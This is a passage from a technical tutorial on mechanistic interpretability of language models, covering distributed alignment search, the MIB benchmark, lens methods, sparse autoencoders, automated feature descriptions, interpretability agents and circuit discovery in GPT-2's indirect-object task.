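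Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for this part by training. It is distributed in that the country may occupy directions that involve many of the vector's numbers. To find "which country is asked about", an analyst would take these steps:

1. Write the causal model and collect pairs of prompts, with the output it predicts for each swap.
2. Choose a position and layer, such as the last word after layer 15.
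3. Choose a number of directions *k*, and start with *k* random directions at right angles to each other. They form the rows of a matrix *R*, each of length 1.
4. For each pair, replace the base vector's values along these directions with those of the source: *h*′ = *h*(base) + *R*ᵀ(*R h*(source) − *R h*(base)).
5. Run the remaining layers on *h*′ and adjust *R* to make the predicted output more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
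6. Measure how often the output matches the prediction on new pairs.

For example, let *h*(base) be (1, 2), *h*(source) be (8, 3) and the only direction be (0.6, 0.8). The base has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along this direction, and the source has 7.2. The swap adds the difference, 5, times the direction to *h*(base), which gives (4, 6). This vector has the source's value of 7.2 along the direction and keeps the base's value at right angles to it.

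The last step gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output. If 150 of 200 swaps do, the accuracy is 75%. The pairs need to include cases where the answer should stay the same, because otherwise a method could score well by copying everything from the source. They should also include countries absent from training, for the same reason as with probes.

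The causal model has to describe what the network does, even when the network's answer is wrong. Moving "Australia" into the prompt about France should therefore make our model output "Sydney".

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared DAS with other methods on a benchmark with one track for locating causal variables and another for circuits. The causal-variable track has five tasks:

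- In multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, the variables are the position of the right option and its letter.
- Easy school science questions from the ARC dataset use the same two variables.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is whether to carry a one.
- RAVEL asks about cities, with country, continent and language as variables.
- In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the variables are the identity and position of the repeated name.

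The benchmark used Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model was tested on every task. The score was interchange intervention accuracy, except on the sentences about names, where it was the error in predicting a logit difference. Mueller and colleagues left out prompts that a model got wrong, so the benchmark wouldn't include our Sydney prompt.

DAS learns new directions for each variable. The other methods start from an existing way of dividing up the vector and train a mask to select the relevant parts. These parts can be the vector's individual numbers, called neurons in the benchmark; its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most; or features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues swapped the whole vector.

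The table gives some of the scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Country of a city | Position of the right option (ARC) | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 58 (64) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 53 (59) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 48 (54) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 50 (57) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
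| Whole vector | 47 (53) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

DAS was the best method overall, but not in every case. On addition in Gemma-2, it averaged 31, compared with 33 for the mask on neurons. Its overall lead is unsurprising because only DAS could fit its directions to the variable. Its scores show roughly what supervision can achieve, so other methods can be compared against them.

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which is surprising because researchers use these autoencoders to find meaningful units. The comparison covered only two public sets of autoencoders, and people chose the variables in advance. The features may still help researchers discover properties nobody had thought to look for.

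Some scores are also more modest than they look. In RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about a different attribute and should keep their answer, so an intervention that did nothing would be right about half the time. An average of 58 for country is not far above that. The addition results were weak for every method, and at chance for Gemma-2. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

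### More flexible searches

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an open competition on the same benchmark. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through a non-linear function, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. On Llama-3.1 8B, both raised the average score from 58 to 70 for a city's country, from 63 to 72 for its language, and from 75 to 84 and 83 for its continent. On the addition task, the team entered only the simpler method, which scored 53 compared with 54 for DAS.

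A sufficiently flexible search of this kind can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues for this objection and compare it to the problem of probes that memorise their labels. The problem remains even when an interchange intervention changes the output. With enough freedom, the search can learn the lookup itself and write whatever activation produces "Tokyo", even if the model never represented the country separately.

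Two results give some reason to think the gains on RAVEL don't come from flexibility alone. The extra neural network brought no clear benefit over the simpler method there, and the simpler method failed to produce a carry variable. But neither result is a proper control. A better one would run the same search with a scrambled causal model, such as one in which moving Japan into a prompt about capitals should always produce "Cairo". If the search fits the scrambled causal model almost as well as the real one on new pairs, its success on the real one is weak evidence about the language model.

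### Reading a vector as words

All the methods so far need a property chosen in advance. The logit lens doesn't. It takes the vector *h* at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix *U*, as though the remaining layers didn't exist:

logit lens = softmax(*U* norm(*h*))

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For the Sydney prompt, the top token might be "Australian" after layer 12, "Canberra" after layer 20 and "Sydney" after the final layer. This would suggest that the model had computed the correct answer by layer 20 but that later layers outweighed it. The analyst could check this by ablating the later layers' contributions.

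The logit lens assumes that all layers represent words in the same way as the last one. This is roughly true of late layers but less so of earlier ones, where the top tokens are often meaningless. A poor readout is therefore not evidence that the information is missing. The tuned lens addresses the difference between layers by training a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the steps before it.

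They propose the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later positions in each:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Jacobian lens = softmax(*U* norm(*J h*))

The vector would, on average, make the model more likely to output a high-ranking word now or later. The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of which information in the brain is available for report and reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

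On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that require an unstated step, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

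Swapping the unstated step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model computes the step first, and it is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

They also tested whether one representation can serve several purposes. The same swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps ranked the predicted answer first, rising to 101 when the swaps were applied at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

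A separate experiment represented each unstated step by the average activation over prompts that imply it, without using the lens. A few lens directions could express only 10–15% of this average's variance, but swapping the part they expressed changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the average changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the lens part fixed.

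Even so, the model may not be using a word that appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with several tasks. On a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name an author who wrote in that language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

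The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. In roughly the first third of the network, its readouts are mostly noise, and the researchers can't rule out that those layers hold content the lens fails to detect. The poor results for numbers are also ambiguous, since Claude may store small numbers in directions that don't match the words for them.

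## Describing what a neuron, attention head or feature does

To describe a component, researchers start with a part of the model, such as a neuron, and ask what it does, whereas in probing they start with a property and look for it in the model. The description is usually a short phrase, such as "active on the names of capital cities".

### From activations to a description

Suppose an analyst wants to describe a neuron in layer 15 of the invented Sydney model. The usual procedure has five steps:

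1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Collect passages on which the neuron is strongly active, moderately active and inactive.
3. Write a description that fits the active passages but not the inactive ones.
4. Use the description to predict the neuron's activations on new passages, and compare the predictions with the real values.
5. Change the neuron's activation and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

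The passages with the strongest activations often fit several descriptions. If they mention Paris, London and Tokyo, both "capital cities" and "very large cities" fit. Passages about New York and Canberra would show which description is better, but the analyst won't see them without also sampling passages with moderate and zero activations.

The last step is needed because a component that responds to something doesn't necessarily make the model write it. A neuron that is active on the names of capital cities might raise the probability of the matching country's name, since "Paris" is often followed by "France".

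An attention head has no single activation, so the analyst records which positions it attends to and uses patching to see what its output changes. For the head that added 0.51 to our model's preference for Sydney, the description might be "finds the country in the prompt and promotes its largest city". If that is right, the head should attend to "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is" and promote Toronto over Ottawa.

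### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no short description fits all four.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. If each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once, the features interfere little with each other, but each neuron takes part in many of them. In the one-layer model, a direction for Arabic script involves at least 27 neurons to a noticeable degree. The single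 neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token, A, B, C or D. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A correctly but has to guess among the other three. Its loss, the average negative log probability of the right token, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, which is harder to describe. The team had tried to build models without superposition, and gave up partly for this reason.

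### Sparse autoencoders

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for better units in its activations. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features, first computes an activation for every feature *i*,

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ),

and then rebuilds the vector from them:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training sets the detecting weights *e*ᵢ, the directions *d*ᵢ and the constants *b* and *c*ᵢ to minimise the average of

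loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ.

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The sum penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

For example, let *x* be (3, 4), *λ* be 0.1 and *b* be zero. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the vector exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a loss of 0.5. The penalty favours one feature that matches the vector over two that add up to it. All directions have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

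Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their model's 512 neurons. Most of their analysis concerns an autoencoder with 4,096 features. A member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. On the MIB benchmark, however, features did no better than neurons.

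The loss does not reward meaning, however. Researchers hope that the features a model uses also give the sparsest reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true directions were known. The data came from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each vector combined about 20 of them, and some directions were far more common than others. Four popular autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each vector, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

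Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. But the artificial task may be harder than the real one, because it has 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, while the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B had 80 to 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions.

With real models, researchers can at least check whether two autoencoders learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, the autoencoders had 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. Some features are more robust. Bricken and colleagues found a close counterpart of their Arabic feature in a second transformer, with a correlation of 0.91.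 A list of features is probably best regarded as one possible way to divide up the activations.

### Scoring a description

An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model write the descriptions and usually another one test them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trace this approach to Bills and colleagues, who applied it to neurons in 2023. Several scores are now in use:

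- Simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, has a language model predict the activation at each token from the description. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection shows a language model whole passages and asks which ones activate the component.
- Fuzzing marks certain tokens in each passage and asks whether they are the ones that activate it.
- Generation has a language model write new texts that fit the description. The analyst then checks whether they activate the component.
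- Intervention scores measure whether the description predicts the component's effect on the output.

Suppose the simulator is given the description "names of capital cities" and the passage "We flew from Ottawa to Sydney". It predicts activations of 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0 for the six words, and the real values are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 3. The correlation is 0.93 even though the component also responds to Sydney, which is not a capital, so a high correlation can hide exceptions that an analyst would want to know about.

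Simulation is also expensive. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Generating texts from a description is a good way to expose descriptions that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes as instructions for web development. Texts written from this description did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAGE* (2025) makes such tests part of writing the description. Its GPT-5 agents start from four candidate descriptions and revise them through repeated experiments.

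To compute an intervention score, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a description of what activates a feature and asked whether the feature would make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. They also set the Arabic feature to zero, which made Arabic text less likely, and held it at its maximum after the prefix "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which made the model write text that matched the feature's description. This evidence is stronger than a good activation score because the autoencoder had no access to the model's output during training.

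### The problem with the strongest activations

All the scores based on activations depend on which passages the analyst selects. Suppose the judge in a detection test receives the description "names of capital cities", 50 passages that activate the component and 50 that don't. It accepts 40 of the activating passages and 10 of the others. Then

precision = 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80

recall = 40 / 50 = 0.80.

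Precision is the share of accepted passages that really activate the component, and recall is the share of activating passages that the judge accepts. Suppose the analyst had drawn ten activating passages from each of five levels of activation:

| Level of activation | Passages | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10 | 10 |
| Strong | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 10 | 9 |
| Weak | 10 | 7 |
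| Weakest | 10 | 4 |

If all 50 passages came from the strongest level and the judge accepted every one, recall would rise to 1.00 and precision to 50/60, or 0.83, even though the description would be no better.

Testing an equal number of passages from each activation level can still make a description look better than it is, because weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones. If 1,000 activating passages in ordinary text divide into 20, 30, 50, 200 and 700 from strongest to weakest, the judge would accept about 515 of them, a recall of 0.52. Precision falls even more. Suppose it is 0.80 on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but only one passage in 1,000 activates the component in ordinary text. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would accept 80 of the 100 that activate it and 19,980 of the 99,900 that don't, so fewer than one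 in 200 accepted passages would be correct.

The Arabic feature shows the same pattern in a real model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the output, which is a reason to report results for each activation level separately. They also warn that many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines their weaker activations.

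*SAE-Audit* (2026), which examines predictions about clinical trials, suggests that pass rates depend heavily on the test. In a standard test on the passages with the strongest activations, 46% of autoencoder features passed, compared with 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. In a harder test, the figures fell to 25%, 7% and 4%. If the features that passed the harder test had also passed the standard one, about half of those that passed the standard test failed the harder one.

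### Features from untrained networks

High scores could also reflect patterns in the text that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on both versions, and had Llama-3.1 70B describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well on fuzzing as the trained networks' did.

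As a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores then fell close to chance. The random networks' good scores therefore seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector. A simple calculation shows how such structure can survive random weights. If the input is a sparse sum of features, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

*W*(Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) = Σ *z*ᵢ(*Wd*ᵢ).

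The directions change, but the same features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in small experiments that random networks make their activations sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

The features themselves differed between trained and random networks. The team measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the total activation that falls on one token. A feature active only on "Sydney" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four city names has 2 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random networks it tended to stay low, so most features responded to one or a few tokens.

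Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. They found many features for single tokens, could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training creates richer structure. According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the later results as valid but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline. The entropy results fit this explanation, since a description like "active on the word 'Sydney'" is easy to write and test. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained models.

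The random-network control casts less doubt on individual features that have been shown to affect the output. A random network makes no useful predictions, so disabling one of its features can't worsen them the way disabling the Arabic feature worsens the prediction of Arabic text.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their versions either fixed the features' directions or the weights that detect them at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When the researchers used the features to edit facts, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

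This is a more direct challenge, but the restrictions leave room for learning. With fixed directions, training can still choose when each feature is active. In the version with limited movement, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can have a learned perpendicular component of up to 0.6. That is large in 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Removing training altogether makes a bigger difference. In *SAE-Audit*, an untrained set of random directions detected only 19 clinical attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 58 for the trained autoencoder and 5 for single neurons.

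Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, try to measure how abstract a feature is, which the usual scores miss. In random pairs of one feature that depends on context and one that depends on a token, their measure rated the contextual feature as more abstract 73–84% of the time. They also examined features that can be used to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Most of the effective features tracked position in the text rather than harmful intent, so a feature can be useful for an intervention even when its obvious description is wrong.

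### How descriptions fail

A low score doesn't show whether the description is poor or the feature has no clear meaning. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these cases apart. The tool shows an expert 20 activating passages from four levels of activation, along with scored descriptions from three language models. The expert assigns the feature to one of five categories, and a classifier extends the expert's judgments to features nobody has inspected.

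Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the range of their final counts. The examples are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the passages | "Capital cities", for a feature active on capitals | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no common pattern | Passages about capitals, invoices and rugby | 7,123–7,613 |
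| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a pattern in the wording | "Cities", for a feature active on names ending in "-burg" | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit the topic or tone | "Cities", for a feature active on cities in war reports | 243–731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | One feature for all capitals except Ottawa, and another for Ottawa | 18–57 |

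Incoherent splitting is easy to miss because each description can look correct by itself. In one real example, one feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another was active on "state". An expert had to compare the two to see that the first covered every such word except "state".

All three experts found noisy activation to be the main problem. If they are right, better prompts for the describing model would help with only a small share of the failures, and developers would need to improve the autoencoder. But the experts gave final labels to only 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, so the classifier produced nearly all of these counts.

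Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 features, which one team member labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, and the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. Macro-F1 averages accuracy over the categories and has a maximum of 1. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, particularly for missed syntax and missed context, where the experts differed most.

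A baseline that relied on automatic scores alone recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% as "well explained", while individual experts recognised 67–87%. Language models can evidently give a high score to a description of passages in which an expert sees no pattern.

### Whether non-specialists understand the results

Even accurate descriptions may be of little use to people outside the field, who usually see them as labels in a complicated chart. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application in which a second model explains such charts in plain language. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the application shows features with labels such as "country-related terms" and describes how they contribute to the answer.

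Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the application and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three kinds of analysis. Novices got 95% right, users with intermediate experience of language models 98%, and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23).

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts. But a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference between the two groups, especially when nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. They report no comparison group that saw the charts without the explanations, so the high scores may reflect easy questions. Users also often asked the person running the session for help.

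The application checks its explanations automatically, and this check confirmed 96–98% of the claims about features and their connections. For feature labels, the check compares the explanation with the label the system had already assigned. The system generates those labels from the tokens with the strongest activations, so a label that is too narrow or too broad can pass the check and be presented to the reader as verified.

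### Agents that run the experiments

Language models can also choose the experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 components that earlier researchers had identified as important for a task, and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, read activations with the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and tested them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 experiments per component, then grouped components with similar roles.

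The researchers compared the agent's descriptions with published human analyses of six tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest human one. The agent often agreed with the human analyses but rarely matched them fully. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one pass, did about equally well.

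Haklay and colleagues argue that this comparison is a poor test, partly because the human descriptions can be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had called one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an accurate description by the agent would have counted as an error.

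The comparison also ignores how a system reached its answer. The agent tested whether its hypotheses held for other verbs, for companies instead of people, and for sentences in which both people act. The one-pass system could not run these tests, but it received the same credit for the same conclusion. Random guessing also succeeds more often when there are fewer possible answers. For a task with only two groups of components, a judge that picked at random would be right half the time.

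Memorisation is perhaps the most serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the task with Mary and John without giving it any experimental results, it listed the published components and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised them. A reader of Claude's reports could easily have missed the memorisation, because Claude hadn't mentioned it during the analysis and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another task, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one.

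To see whether Claude used the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed their results with randomly shuffled values:

(1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once *α* exceeded 0.7, which would not happen if Claude relied on memory alone. Below that, the noise had little effect, perhaps because Claude fell back on what it remembered or because the mixture still contained enough of the original pattern to interpret.

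As an alternative that needs no human descriptions, they propose exchanging the weights of two attention heads. If the heads have the same role, the model's predictions should barely change. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends separately from those that determine what it adds, and average the two changes to get a distance between the heads. A standard measure, the silhouette score, then shows whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. For a head with an average distance of *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, it is

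(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

With distances of 0.2 and 0.3, a head would score 0.33. Across five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the human groupings, from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, and from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's. The agent therefore found some real structure, though usually less than people had. The measure evaluates only the grouping, so the agent can score well for putting two heads together even if it describes both wrongly.

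## Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour

Descriptions of individual heads and features don't explain how these parts work together to produce an answer. To find that out, researchers start from a behaviour and look for its circuit, the set of components and connections that carries it out.

The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues followed through training belong to one of the smallest known circuits, in which they depend on a previous-token head. Suppose a text contains "Captain Orrin" and later the word "Captain" again. At "Orrin", the previous-token head records that the word before was "Captain". At the second "Captain", an induction head uses that record to attend to "Orrin" and makes it more likely as the next word.

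### The procedure

For the invented Sydney model, an analyst could search for a circuit in six steps:

1. Narrow the behaviour. "Gets capitals wrong" is too vague. A better target is the model's preference for the largest city on prompts of the form "The capital of … is", for countries where it makes this mistake.
2. Build pairs of original and altered prompts that differ only in what the analyst wants to trace, such as the country or the requested attribute. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.
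3. Choose a measure, such as the logit difference between Sydney and Canberra.
4. Locate the components and connections that matter, by patching each one and keeping those that change the measure.
5. Interpret them, using the methods for describing single heads and features.
6. Test the whole circuit. Ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour remains, then ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears.

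*Query Circuits* (2025) describes the two checks in the last step as tests of sufficiency and necessity. A circuit can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test if the network has another way to produce the same answer.

### The indirect-object study

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, followed roughly this procedure to study how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name at the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Later researchers have tested their own methods on this task more than on any other. A simple way to solve it is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

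The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. For the altered sentences, the team kept the templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Fred gave a drink to", so no name is repeated and there is no single right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over these altered sentences. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit depends on.

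Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including effects that pass through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly change the scores of the two names, then for heads that determine where the first group attends, and so on. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads this way and grouped them into seven classes.

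| Class of head | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went" and gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | "to" | Reads the signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
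| Name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Lowers the scores of the names it attends to |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Takes over if the name movers are disabled |

The evidence for each role comes from separate experiments. For example, the team checked whether name movers copy any name they attend to. They multiplied the vectors of many names by the matrices that determine what a head adds, and looked at which words the result promoted. The input name was among the top five words in over 95% of cases for the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

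Another experiment tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. Giving them a false position for the first "John" lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads seem to pass on a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name itself.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The team suspects this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

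### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit on three criteria. To test faithfulness, they ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the remaining logit difference. It was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a network has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them performs perfectly. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the full model and compares them again:

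incompleteness = | *F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*) |

Here *F* is the average logit difference. If *K* is the only route in the circuit, removing it makes the circuit fail, but the model still succeeds by the other route, so the score is high. The 26-head circuit did well when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the team searched for the worst sets, they found some with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and these high-scoring sets mix heads from several classes in ways the team couldn't interpret.

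The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. Because of the backup heads, removing one head may have no effect until others are gone, so a head passes if removing it changes the logit difference enough after some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the required change was only 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, it would have been the better circuit, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

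Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating Mary should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also left the feed-forward blocks out of their analysis, although the model can't do the task if every feed-forward block after the first layer is disabled.

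### Scoring circuits on a common scale

The size of a gap in logit difference depends on the task and the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use a normalised score in MIB, the benchmark whose track for causal variables came up in connection with probing. If *m* is the logit difference,

faithfulness = [ *m*(circuit) − *m*(everything ablated) ] / [ *m*(full model) − *m*(everything ablated) ]

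Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 2.6 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than ablating everything, and 1 means it matches the full model.

The score depends on the fully ablated network as well as the circuit. If an average-based ablation left a logit difference of 2.0 instead of 0.2, the same circuit would score only 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60. The score can also exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out opposing components, such as the negative name movers, may produce a larger logit difference than the full model.

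Faithfulness usually rises with the size of the circuit, so a method could look better just because its circuits are larger. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and combines the results in two ways:

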